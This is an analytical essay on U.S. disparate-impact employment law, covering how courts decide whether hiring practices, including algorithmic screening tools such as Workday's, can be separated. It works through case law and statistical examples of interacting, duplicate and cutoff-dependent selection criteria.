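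The Sixth Circuit had also refused the exception two years earlier. In that case, Black employees of Nashville's water department challenged several promotion practices, including tailoring a job's qualifications to a favoured candidate and interviewing selectively. According to Midpage's *Claude Grant v. Metropolitan Gov't of Nashville*, the trial court had analysed the promotion process as a whole, and the appeals court reversed because it considered the practices separable. The appeals court also found that the plaintiffs' statistics did not properly connect promotions with the pools of qualified employees. The more precisely plaintiffs describe the harmful practices, the more easily an employer can argue that they could have tested each one separately.

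### An automated ranking at Kelly Air Force Base

An earlier Fifth Circuit case, *Munoz v. Orr* (Benavides, 2000), involved overlapping criteria in a computer system that ranked employees for promotion. Jesus and Manuel Muñoz, brothers who worked as civilians at Kelly Air Force Base near San Antonio, sued in 1985 on behalf of Hispanic men there. They alleged that Hispanic men received a smaller share of promotions than their share of the civilian workforce.

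Employees did not apply for promotions. When a job opened, the Personnel Placement and Referral System considered every eligible employee within a set area, which could be the base or the entire Air Force. It applied a job requirement, dropped the employees who did not meet it, and repeated this with more specific requirements until it had the desired number of names. It broke ties by appraisal score, then by awards, then by length of service. Staff checked the ranked list by hand and sent it to an official, who chose one person.

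People influenced the result at several points. A three-person team chose and ranked the skills a job needed, and the program's requirements came from that ranking. Supervisors largely controlled the appraisal scores and awards. The selecting official could choose anyone on the final list. Unlike a modern screening model, the program did not learn its requirements from data.

The plaintiffs asked to see the algorithm. The trial judge examined it in private, concluded that it contained no evidence of discrimination, and ordered it sealed. Because the plaintiffs did not object at the time, the Fifth Circuit could correct only a plain error, and it found none. Benavides thought the refusal had probably done little harm, because the plaintiffs already had detailed information about the program's inputs and knew the weight of each factor used to break ties. He conceded that the refusal might have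 made it harder to identify which part of the system was responsible.

Reading the program in private was a poor test for disparate impact, because a program that contains nothing about ethnicity can still produce a large disparity. To find out whether it does, someone has to run it on real employees and compare the results.

The plaintiffs' own attempt to measure the disparity was flawed. Their only expert, Dr. Benz, relied on a table in which two columns should have added up to 100% but did not in seven of 20 cases, and one total was 8.33%. He assumed from the start that the system discriminated, did not check the data the plaintiffs compiled for him, and did not consider whether education or experience explained the differences in promotion rates. The trial judge excluded his evidence and granted the Air Force summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

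Some of the little evidence that remained was relevant to separability. The plaintiffs pointed out that, in data from one of the Air Force's experts, using appraisal scores to break ties had a statistically significant disparate impact on Hispanic men in 1987. Benavides considered this an isolated result that did not support a claim of systemic discrimination. Still, the result suggests that someone with the right records could measure at least one part of the system separately.

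The Fifth Circuit never decided whether the whole system could be separated. Benavides accepted that the overlap between the secret algorithm and supervisors' decisions might make their effects hard to separate. But he had no adequate statistical study to support that conclusion, and the plaintiffs had already lost for lack of evidence of a disparity. Eight years later, the court in *McClain* included in its reasoning his remark that plaintiffs may struggle to isolate one step when a system uses "tightly integrated and overlapping criteria."

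Overlap between requirements can make stage-by-stage figures misleading even when the records are complete. Suppose a program screens 100 Hispanic men, and the same 30 lack both a required skill and a required kind of experience. If the program checks the skill first, the skill requirement removes 30 men and the experience requirement removes none. Checking experience first reverses those figures. Yet each requirement would exclude all 30 men on its own. An analyst can discover this by applying each requirement to everyone screened, but not by looking only at who passed each stage.

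### Missing records

The exception's wording fits worst when a process cannot be separated only because records are missing, since its elements could have been separated when the employer made its decisions. But if a court held the missing records against the applicants, it would reward the employer for not keeping them.

*McClain* suggests a way to deal with this. The workers had to prove inseparability, and they did so mainly with testimony about how supervisors behaved. The company replied that its bid sheets would separate the process, but its bad records undermined that argument. The court only had to find that the employer had suggested no workable separation, and did not have to hold that missing data make a process inseparable.

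This approach gives employers a reason to keep good data without extending the exception to every badly documented test. It does not resolve cases in which the parts are plainly distinct but nobody can reconstruct their results.

| Ground | What it is a fact about | What would allow an analyst to test the parts |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed criteria | The process | Usually nothing after the event, unless the decisions reveal a consistent unwritten rule |
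| Overlapping or interacting criteria | The process, although its importance depends on the data | Each person's result on every criterion, including people whom an earlier criterion excluded |
| Poor records | The evidence | Complete and reliable records |

### Stages and the judgments within them

A process can be separable into stages even when nobody can separate the judgments within a stage. At Westinghouse Savannah River, the human resources department checked applicants for minimum qualifications. A manager, sometimes with two colleagues, then chose whom to interview based on qualities such as teamwork, leadership and communication. A three-person panel interviewed the chosen candidates and rated them on the same qualities. An employee named Anderson challenged both the interview selections and the final choice.

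Her statistician had measured each stage. Compared with their share of qualified applicants, Black applicants were underrepresented by 6.64 standard deviations among those chosen for interview. Compared with their share of interviewees, they were underrepresented by 2.38 standard deviations among those who got the job. She still lost in the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The majority said her figures did not account for factors such as demeanour and answers to interview questions.

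Judge Gregory dissented on this point in *Anderson v. Westinghouse Savannah River Co.* He objected that these factors were the judgments the plaintiff was challenging, and asked how anyone could quantify teamwork to control for it. His objection is persuasive, because if interviewers' impressions of demeanour are the suspected cause of a disparity, controlling for them would also remove the disparity from the figures. The 1991 exception did not decide the case, since the majority assumed that the plaintiff had identified a practice. But the case shows that a plaintiff who can isolate a stage may still face a demand to break down the human judgment inside it.

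When stages produce clear results, plaintiffs have good reasons to avoid the exception. The Cook County Department of Corrections, in Chicago, put applicants for correctional officer jobs through five stages. According to Law and the Workplace's *7th Circuit Reverses Denial of Class Certification for Disparate Impact Subclasses* (2022), these were two written exams, a fitness test, a discretionary review and a discretionary final review. Simpson, a rejected Black applicant, proposed a class of all unsuccessful Black applicants and a separate subclass for each stage.

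After the trial court refused to certify any of them, his lawyers appealed only for the two exams and the fitness test, the stages that were easiest to isolate. Impact Fund's *Responding to the Restriction of Employment Discrimination Class Actions* says that giving up the fourth stage was especially hard. In that stage, a small group of decision-makers eliminated Black applicants at much higher rates than white applicants. The appeal succeeded in January 2022, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois later certified a class action in *Simpson et al v. Cook County Sheriff's Office et al*.

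### How broadly a plaintiff may describe a practice

A plaintiff may not need the exception if the court accepts a broad description of the practice. The leading example concerns layoffs at the District of Columbia's Child and Family Services Agency. Budget cuts for 2011 reduced its full-time positions from 892 to 840, but the agency dismissed 115 people and then hired several dozen new ones. About 73% of its staff were African American, compared with 93% of the people it dismissed. About 70 of the dismissals came from eliminating two job categories that supported social workers, and 67 of those employees were African American.

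The two sides' experts reached opposite conclusions because they divided the process differently. The plaintiffs' expert compared dismissal rates across the agency and found that it had dismissed 15.5% of African American employees and 5.6% of others. The District's expert treated the layoffs as seven sets of decisions, one for each affected job category. In a category where the agency had dismissed everyone, the dismissal rate was 100% for both Black and white employees, so he counted no excess dismissals of Black employees. He found no significant disparity in the remaining categories.

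His method left out the choice of which jobs to eliminate, and that choice caused most of the dismissals. If an employer abolishes a job held almost entirely by Black workers, a comparison within that job will never show a disparity, however large the effect across the workforce. Component analysis can therefore miss a disparity when the list of components is incomplete.

In *Davis v. District of Columbia*, the trial court did not consider the statistics because it held that a mass layoff was not a particular employment practice. The appeals court reversed. Judge Pillard (2019) held that plaintiffs may challenge an "identifiable practice, criterion, or bundle of criteria" behind a specific event such as a round of layoffs. She identified two practices: choosing two job categories to eliminate, and letting managers use their own judgment to choose which positions to cut elsewhere. She also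 treated the agency-wide figures as relevant to whether these practices together had a racial impact.

Judge Katsas, dissenting, argued that the plaintiffs had challenged the layoffs as a whole and had even denied that the agency targeted particular jobs. In his view, they therefore had to show that the elements of the process were inseparable, and they had forfeited that argument by not raising it when they opposed summary judgment. To challenge two practices instead, they would have needed separate statistics for each. He also warned that liability for imbalance alone would push employers towards racial balancing and raise constitutional questions. The Justice Department went further in a June 2026 opinion, declaring disparate-impact liability under Title VII unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

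Katsas was right that the statute requires separate proof for separate practices unless the exception applies. But Pillard's approach has an advantage over a challenge to "the layoffs", because it identifies decisions the agency can defend. It also leaves some uncertainty about how many criteria can be grouped together before the group amounts to the whole decision process.

In 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the plaintiffs' statistics established a disparate impact. But in *Davis v. District of Columbia*, more than thirteen years after they first sued, it ruled for the District on business necessity. The court assessed the two practices separately. It accepted that the agency had reasonably replaced the eliminated jobs with a more skilled position and had chosen the other cuts to limit the harm to its work, and it found that the plaintiffs had offered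 no adequate alternative. Selmi's *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006) had already found that plaintiffs rarely won such claims outside cases about written tests, partly because courts readily accepted employers' justifications.

### The limit in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*

In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court made it much harder to challenge discretion across a large company. Women who worked for Wal-Mart wanted to bring a nationwide class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. To do so, they had to show that their claims shared a common question. The Court held that a policy of leaving decisions to local managers was not enough, because proof that one manager misused discretion does not show that another did. The plaintiffs needed to show "a common mode of exercising discretion that pervades the entire company", as the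 Sixth Circuit explained when it applied the decision to Cintas.

*Dukes* was about class actions and did not interpret the 1991 exception. But plaintiffs who argue that a process is inseparable emphasise that managers followed no common criteria, which makes it harder to show that the managers' decisions had something in common, as a class action requires. At Cintas, thousands of managers at hundreds of facilities made hiring decisions, and the company's experts said that some locations had hired more women than expected while others had hired fewer. The Sixth Circuit upheld the refusal to certify a class.

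*Dukes* also affects the remedy. The Supreme Court held that an employer may contest each worker's eligibility for back pay, and rejected a plan to estimate the total from a sample of claims. The plaintiff in the Cintas case proposed to multiply the number of jobs that women had lost by the wages for those jobs, then share the money among the class. The Sixth Circuit considered this plan even worse than the one in *Dukes*, because a woman rejected in 1999 would receive the same amount as one rejected in 2004. Three years before *Dukes*, the Fifth Circuit had approved a similar division of the 127 lost promotions at Lufkin.

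## Whether a trained model counts as one practice

Plaintiffs need the 1991 exception only when they challenge several practices together. If a trained model is itself a particular employment practice, a rejected applicant can name the model, show its disparate impact and make the employer justify it, without proving that its parts cannot be separated. But Title VII does not define "employment practice." A plaintiff could identify the practice as a single feature, the trained model, the model with its cutoff, the employer's whole hiring pipeline, or a vendor's product that many employers use.

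### Five possible practices

The choice can determine whether there is a disparity to challenge. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an insurance company. A knockout question removes 100 men and 200 women, and a model scores the rest. The company passes everyone who scores at least 70 to recruiters, who interview them and hire 54 men and 45 women.

| Practice | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
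|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a cutoff of 70 | 270 of 900 (30%) | 180 of 800 (22.5%) | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| Same model with a cutoff of 60 | 540 of 900 (60%) | 440 of 800 (55%) | 0.92 | 2.1 |
| Whole pipeline | 54 of 1,000 (5.4%) | 45 of 1,000 (4.5%) | 0.83 | 0.9 |

A woman who challenges the model with its cutoff of 70 has strong statistical evidence. Her evidence is weaker if she challenges the whole pipeline, because chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the pipeline's about a third of the time. The recruiters narrowed the gap by hiring 25% of the women they interviewed and 20% of the men. The insurer cannot use that to defend the model, because *Teal* held that a balanced final result does not excuse a harmful practice.

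Each choice also changes what she has to prove.

| Practice she names | What she must prove | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A feature, such as gaps in employment | The model's use of that feature lowers women's selection rate | Learning which features the model uses, and isolating the effect of one |
| The trained model | The model gives women lower scores, and the scores cost them interviews or jobs | A score excludes nobody until the employer acts on it |
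| The model with its cutoff | Women reach the cutoff at a lower rate than men | The employer may move the cutoff between vacancies, or never set one |
| The whole pipeline | Women receive offers at a lower rate, and nobody can separate the pipeline's elements | The employer may have results for each stage |
| A vendor's product | The product has a disparate impact across employers, and Title VII covers the vendor | Employers may use the product in different ways |

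The model together with its cutoff is usually the most workable practice to challenge, because it produces a pass or a fail and the employer knows what it has to defend. The trained model alone is less complete, since two employers could receive identical scores and reject different people. If recruiters work down a ranked list instead of applying a fixed cutoff, the plaintiff has to reconstruct where they stopped for each vacancy.

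A claim against the insurer's whole pipeline would probably fail. The insurer's records show that 90% of men and 80% of women passed the knockout question. That stage is easy to measure on its own, so the plaintiff could hardly argue that the pipeline's elements are inseparable.

### The comparison with a written test

Courts already treat a written test as one practice. The workers in *Griggs* did not have to show which questions on the aptitude tests Black candidates got wrong. Duke Power acted on the total score, so a wrong answer mattered only through its effect on that total. Similarly, a feature in a screening model usually matters only through its effect on the model's score. The 1991 interpretive memorandum supports this comparison because it lets a court analyse the components of a single test together.

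The comparison is weaker when one of the model's inputs is itself a test, such as a personality test given to applicants. If the test result only raises or lowers the model's final score, it resembles one section of an exam. If the employer also rejects everyone below a minimum personality score, that minimum has its own selection rate and is a separate practice.

A model can also change more often than a printed test. Suppose a vendor retrains its model in April and again in September, giving it new weights each time. The employer has then used three formulas in one year, though it may call them all by the same name. An analyst should compare the three formulas' results on the same applications before combining the year's figures.

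Another difference is that a test's author can normally explain why each question is there, whereas a developer may be unable to explain a model's weights. This makes the model harder to justify but doesn't turn it into several practices.

### Consistency, replicability and flatness

Two law professors, Kim and Eisler (2026), argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that three properties of algorithms make disparate-impact law a better fit for them than for the human decision-makers it was meant to regulate.

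The first is that an algorithm applies the same criteria, with the same weights, to every applicant. A manager may judge two identical resumes differently because of fatigue, mood or the order in which they arrive, which makes it hard to show that a pattern of rejections came from one practice and not from many unrelated decisions. An analyst can run a set of applications through an algorithm, divide the results by race and test the gap for statistical significance.

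Kim and Eisler use "replicability" to mean that an analyst can run the algorithm again, with the same inputs or altered ones, under controlled conditions. They think this supplies the identifiable practice that was missing in *Dukes*, where thousands of managers exercised their own judgment. It would also help with the later steps of a claim. The employer would have to explain why it needs these features with these weights. The plaintiff could propose removing a feature, retraining the model on more representative data or using a simpler model, and then measure the difference, whereas a manager's thinking can't be redesigned in this way.

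They answer the complaint that models are black boxes by arguing that models are flat. A manager's decision may combine explicit criteria, unconscious bias, office culture and emotion, each of which could exclude people on its own. A model may perform billions of calculations, but it has "one set of inputs, one set of weights, and one output", with no competing motives for an analyst to separate.

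Flatness is the weakest of the three as a legal argument. A disparate-impact claim does not depend on motive, so the number of motives a decision-maker has should not matter. Kim and Eisler argue more convincingly that a plaintiff can measure a disparity from a model's inputs and outputs alone. They add that an employer whose engineers cannot explain a model will struggle to show that the model is job related.

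Their conclusion that an algorithm "is a particular employment practice" also needs a qualification. The statute concerns a practice that an employer uses, and an unused algorithm affects no one. The employer uses the algorithm together with some way of acting on its output, such as a cutoff.

Pauline Kim, by contrast, argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that disparate-impact doctrine is "a poor fit" for algorithmic employment decisions. As Kim and Eisler summarise her argument, the elements of a claim do not fit data-driven systems well. When one employer uses one fixed model with one cutoff, Kim and Eisler have the stronger argument, at least on naming the practice. Pauline Kim's doubt is stronger when the model's output is random, when several models work together, or when each employer has its own version.

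### Models with random outputs

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same resume can score 68 on one run and 72 on the next, failing and then passing a cutoff of 70. Kim and Eisler call algorithmic outputs deterministic, but a model used this way is not. They also make a weaker claim, which is enough for their argument, that a language model draws its outputs from a fixed distribution, so the pattern across many applicants stays stable even when individual results vary. They cite a 2025 study by Jiafu An and colleagues, in which prominent language models evaluated about 361,000 resumes and showed consistent racial and gender disparities.

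Some arithmetic shows why group figures can be stable. Let qᵢ be the chance that applicant i passes on any one run. The expected selection rate for a group of n applicants is the average of these chances:

expected selection rate = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

If the random variation is independent across applicants, the rate on a single run typically differs from this average by no more than 1 / (2√n). For 1,000 applicants, that is about 1.6 percentage points. Averaging the results of 25 runs on all the applications reduces the difference to about 0.3 points. An analyst can therefore estimate the disparity closely, even though nobody can predict whether a borderline applicant will pass.

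The distribution stays fixed only if the model, its instructions and its settings stay the same. A recruiter who asks a language model for "strong communicators" and one who asks for "people who will fit a young team" are applying different criteria with the same software. If every recruiter can write new instructions for every vacancy, the process starts to resemble the one at Home Depot, where store managers made subjective judgments without written criteria. A plaintiff would then have to show that the instructions made little difference, or challenge recruiters' freedom to write them.

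### Systems built from several models

Many hiring systems contain more than one model. One might extract skills from a resume, another might compare those skills with the job description, and a third might rank the candidates. Kim and Eisler acknowledge such chains when they note that a rejected applicant cannot see which algorithm handled intake, parsing or scoring. A chain of models fits poorly with their description of an algorithm as one model with one set of weights.

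A system of several models can be replicable without being flat, because an analyst can rerun the whole chain. Whether it counts as one practice should depend on what each model does to applicants. If the first two models only supply information to the third, and the employer acts only on the final ranking, the chain works like a single test marked in three steps. If the first model rejects half the applicants and another ranks the rest, the system makes two selections, each with its own selection rate.

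### The Workday case: what Mobley had to plead

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a California federal court, has raised several of these questions. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. In one case he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

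Workday replied that it was only a software vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Title VII's definition of an employer includes its agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday's tools the traditional hiring function of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over 40. That employer has made the decision itself, so the spreadsheet's developer is not its agent. She also described a vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Without agent liability, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers would not know what the tool was doing. She rejected the separate theory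 that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself.

Workday argued that Mobley had not identified a specific practice because, by his own account, the tools adapted to each employer's preferences and only some employers required personality tests. Judge Lin held that he had adequately pleaded one, the use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants. She relied on his rejections across many industries and employers to find that, although the tools might vary, he had plausibly alleged "a common component that discriminates".

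A hundred rejections are enough to make an allegation plausible, but they would be weak evidence at trial. If an applicant has a 1% chance of getting each job, and the decisions are independent, 100 applications will produce no offers about 37% of the time. Failing the initial screening 100 times would be stronger evidence, since more people pass that stage, but Mobley would have to prove that he was rejected there.

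### The "unified policy" finding

Mobley next asked to bring his age claim as a collective action, which people in a similar position can choose to join. Lin agreed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). She held that Mobley had "substantially alleged the existence of a unified policy", namely the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants.

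Kim and Eisler give this order a little too much weight when they cite it as an example of a court treating an algorithm as an identifiable practice. At this stage a judge mostly examines the allegations, under a standard close to plausibility, and the only consequence is that other applicants receive notice of the lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard a low bar. Lin expressly left Workday free to show later that its system does not operate in a unified way.

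Her reasoning still helps plaintiffs who want to name a model as the practice. She quoted the statement in *Dukes* that a biased testing procedure would clearly give the applicants it harmed a common claim. She also thought the employers did not all need to give the recommendations the same weight, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Everyone who joined shared the questions of how the system worked and whether it disadvantaged people over 40.

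The order did not settle which scores count as rejections. One Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a resume with those in a job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The collective covers people whom Workday's AI did not recommend. Lin asked whether that meant everyone below "strong", and told the parties to work out a definition. Their definition could change the result, much as the choice between 60 and 70 did for the insurance company.

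Because the collective claim concerns age, *Wards Cove* governs it and the 1991 exception does not apply. Mobley also has a race claim under Title VII, to which the exception can apply. But in 2024 Lin accepted the screening tools as a specific practice that Mobley could name directly, and so did not have to consider whether their elements were separable.

### Later rulings

In July 2025 Lin expanded the collective to include applicants processed by HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024. HiredScore's tools include Spotlight, which compares candidates with a job's requirements, and Fetch, which suggests existing employees and previously unsuccessful applicants for other openings. Workday objected that these tools ran on a separate platform and scored people differently. According to PPC Land, Lin decided that they were part of Workday's application platform and that differences between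 the algorithms could wait until Workday asked her to break up the collective. Her ruling therefore left open whether the tools were one practice.

On 6 March 2026 the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had accepted that argument, HR Dive (2026) reported. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the ruling changed little. It let the age claims continue without deciding whether the tools harmed older people. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

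Another part of the March ruling shows that naming the whole tool may not always be enough. A cancer survivor with asthma alleged disability discrimination, and Lin dismissed her claim because she had not explained how Workday's products disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. The plaintiffs then added allegations that the tools could rely on signs such as medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. Lin let the claim proceed in June, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiff was still challenging the screening tools, but she had to suggest which features might connect them to her disability.

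### The missing data

Kim and Eisler think successful lawsuits over algorithms are rare because plaintiffs lack information, not because the law is inadequate. Applicants may not know that an algorithm screened them, and even those who know see only their own result. The Workday plaintiffs have faced this latter problem even after starting discovery.

In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the data from its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it for tests meant to support legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data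 from Workday.

A replicable model is therefore of limited use to a plaintiff who can neither run it nor see its results. Kim and Eisler propose testing these systems with invented applications, requiring employers to report outcomes by protected group, and giving regulators a right to audit aggregate results. Invented applications can show how a model responds to, for example, an earlier graduation date, but not how many real older applicants it screened out. Reported outcomes would come closer to providing the evidence missing in the Workday case.

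### Vendors and employers' configurations

Workday again pointed to the differences between its tools on 10 November 2026, when it opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. It also asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that two companies built Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. According to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026), the hearing on the age collective is set for 9 March 2027.

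The argument that each configuration is a different practice is stronger for some settings than for others. An on-off switch changes which applicants the tool scores but not the tool itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dealt with that in 2025 by limiting the collective to people whom the AI had actually assessed. Employers that set different cutoffs use the same model, but their complete selection rules differ. The argument is stronger still when the model is retrained for each employer. If a tool learns from each employer's existing workforce, as Mobley alleges one of Workday's does, every employer may end up with different weights, and the models may share little beyond the method that produced them.

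The question is harder when a tool's results depend partly on the job description. A matching tool might apply the same formula to every vacancy, yet favour younger applicants for one job and older applicants for another because the employers ask for different skills. A plaintiff who blames the vendor would need to show that the formula adds a disparity beyond the one the employers' requirements produce.

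Lin replied to the argument about differences that almost every large disparate-impact case includes some regions or divisions with less disparity than others, or with none. A plaintiff can still use statistics to prove the net effect of a shared policy. This reasoning is sound if the same tool harms older applicants at most employers and the size of the harm varies. But pooling the figures can create a gap that doesn't exist at any individual employer.

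Suppose a university and a retailer use the same tool. At the university, 900 older and 100 younger people apply, and 10% of each group pass. At the retailer, 100 older and 900 younger people apply, and half of each group pass. Neither employer has a disparity. Across both employers, however, 140 of 1,000 older applicants passed, compared with 460 of 1,000 younger ones, for an impact ratio of 0.30. The gap arises because most of the older people applied to the employer with the lower pass rate.

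An analyst can avoid this error by comparing age groups within each employer, or preferably each vacancy, and then combining the differences. This comparison requires the applicant records that the plaintiffs could not get from Workday. A large number of applications would not solve the problem. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue. With numbers that large, even a misleading gap would be statistically significant.

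Treating all three tools as one practice is harder to defend than treating any one of them as a practice. Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight both assess an application against a job, but according to PPC Land, Spotlight also considers factors such as location, years of experience and education. Fetch searches for people who might suit another opening, so someone it doesn't select has not failed the same test as someone with a low match. Similarly, an employer that bought a typing test and a lifting test from one supplier would be using two exams. Under Title VII, the plaintiffs would normally have to prove the effect of each tool separately, unless they could show that the tools' effects were inseparable.

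If Lin breaks up the age collective, the people who joined would have to pursue their claims individually, but a screening model could still count as a particular employment practice. An applicant could challenge one employer's use of one version of one tool, with the cutoff that employer applied, and would face fewer of the problems that come with 11,500 customers.

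## Why the parts of a trained model may have no separate effects

Even if the law treats a screening model as one practice, an employer that finds a disparity will want to know which feature caused it. Sometimes no analyst can tell, even with the model, every applicant's record and unlimited time for experiments, because one feature's effect can depend on which other features the model uses. The effects an analyst measures one at a time may therefore not add up to the whole disparity.

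Some notation makes this precise. Suppose an employer has two requirements, A and B, and call the difference between two groups' selection rates the gap. Write v(A) for the gap when the employer applies only A, v(B) for the gap when it applies only B, and v(AB) for the gap when it applies both. With no requirements everyone passes, so that gap, v(∅), is zero. The interaction term is the part of the gap that the separate effects do not explain:

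I = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

If I is zero, A adds the same amount to the gap with or without B, and the two effects are separate. Otherwise, A's effect depends on whether the employer also applies B.

### A gap that needs both requirements

Suppose a model passes only applicants who have both a professional certificate and experience with a certain program. In each of two groups, half the applicants have the certificate and half have the experience, but a larger share of group 1 has both.

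| Per 1,000 applicants | Both | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Group 2 | 200 | 300 | 300 | 200 |

Each requirement alone would pass 500 people from each group, so v(A) and v(B) are both zero. Together they pass 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. The gap is 20 percentage points, the impact ratio is 0.5, and the interaction term accounts for the entire gap.

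An analyst who follows the applicants through the requirements in sequence will blame whichever comes second. If the certificate comes first, 500 people from each group pass it. Of those remaining, 80% in group 1 and 40% in group 2 then meet the experience requirement. Reversing the order makes the certificate look responsible, although the same people pass in the end. A model that uses both features at once does not apply them in any order.

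Removing one requirement at a time gives a different answer. The gap disappears if we drop either the certificate requirement or the experience requirement, so this test attributes all 20 points to each. The two effects then add up to 40 points, although the gap is only 20.

A model can learn to require two qualifications together without anyone writing that rule. If each qualification is coded as 1 or 0, one unit in a neural network can add the two, subtract 1 and replace a negative total with zero. The result is 1 for applicants who have both qualifications and 0 for everyone else.

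### Features that duplicate each other

Now suppose that A and B are copies, so everyone who has one also has the other. In group 1, 40% of applicants have both, compared with 20% in group 2. The employer still requires both.

The gap is again 20 points, but each requirement alone would also produce a gap of 20, so the interaction term is −20. Removing either A or B changes nothing, because the other excludes the same people. An analyst who removes one feature at a time would therefore clear both. An analyst who follows the sequence would blame the first, as with the overlapping skill and experience requirements described earlier. Removing both requirements eliminates the gap, but only because everyone then passes, and the employer has to find another way to choose.

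If inputs A and B are always equal, a model that gives four points for A and none for B produces the same scores as one that gives two points for each. Training could produce either version, so the model's weights do not establish the separate effect of each input. Exact copies are unusual, but near-copies are common in job applications, such as years of experience and years since graduation, or job title and department.

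### The effect of a cutoff

Effects can also fail to add up when the features are independent. Suppose a model adds two independent test scores with equal weight. Each score has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and group 2's average is 0.3 lower on each test. Group 2's average total is therefore 0.6 lower, and each test contributes half of that difference, so the tests have separate effects on the average score.

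The employer, however, applies a cutoff to the total. The total has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so group 2's average total is 0.42 standard deviations below group 1's. A cutoff that passes 20% of group 1 passes 10.3% of group 2.

If group 2's average on one test rose to match group 1's, group 2's selection rate would increase by 4.3 points, to 14.6%. Closing the gap on the other test instead would also add 4.3 points. Closing both gaps would add 9.7 points, more than the 8.6-point sum of the separate effects. The second change adds more than the first because, after the first, more applicants are close enough to the cutoff that a small increase in score would put them above it.

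| Group 1 passing | Group 2 passing | Group 2 after closing one difference | Sum of the two single effects | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.6% | 41.6% | 16.1 points | 16.4 points |
| 20% | 10.3% | 14.6% | 8.6 points | 9.7 points |
| 2% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.0 point | 1.3 points |

The single effects leave only about 2% of the gap unexplained when half of group 1 passes, but nearly a quarter when 2% of the group passes. Inseparability is therefore a matter of degree. At the lenient cutoff, an analyst could fairly say that each test causes about half of the disparity. The same claim would be misleading in the certificate example, because neither requirement causes any disparity without the other.

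### Concurrent criteria

Paetzold and Willborn call the joint use of several requirements "concurrence". They sort cases with two requirements by whether each has a disparate impact alone and whether the pair has one together. In some cases, as in the certificate example, only the pair has an impact. They argue that courts should treat such requirements as incapable of separation, even if complete data exist for each, because analysing them individually cannot reveal what caused the disparity.

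In *Graffam v. Scott Paper* (1994), a federal court in Maine accepted a whole selection process as one practice. The court worried that any other approach would exempt disparities "caused by the interaction of two or more components of the process".

A disparity can also appear only in the combined figures even when the requirements interact little. In Paetzold and Willborn's main example, 240 women and 820 men face a diploma requirement and a requirement of five years' experience. Each requirement satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the impact ratio for the two together is about 0.6. The difference in selection rates is about 8 points for the diploma requirement alone, about 8 for the experience requirement alone, and just under 20 for the two together. Interaction explains only about 3 of those points, and the rest is the sum of the two separate effects.

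Requirements can also produce a larger disparity separately than together. In another of Paetzold and Willborn's examples, with 200 women and 700 men, each requirement has an impact ratio of 0.70, but the pair has a ratio of 0.81. Many of the men meet one requirement and fail the other, so the combination also excludes a large share of them. Paetzold and Willborn would still let women challenge either requirement, consistent with the rule in *Teal* that a balanced final result is no defence.

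Their approach works less well for duplicate requirements. If requirements A and B each have an impact alone and the pair also has one, they would make plaintiffs challenge A and B individually. If the employer proves that A is necessary but cannot justify B, a court could forbid B, but the same applicants would still fail A. They recognise the underlying problem in their introduction, with the example of a diploma rule that has no further impact among people who have already passed a justified test.

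### Dividing the gap with the Shapley value

When separate effects do not add up to the gap, an analyst can still use a formula to divide it among the features. The best-known method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share a group's winnings among the players of a cooperative game. Here the features are the players and the gap is the winnings.

The method adds the features to the model one at a time and records how much the gap changes when each one joins. It repeats this for every possible order and gives each feature its average change. For two features, the share of A is:

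φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½[v(AB) − v(B)]

With n features, the share of feature k is a sum over every set S of the other features:

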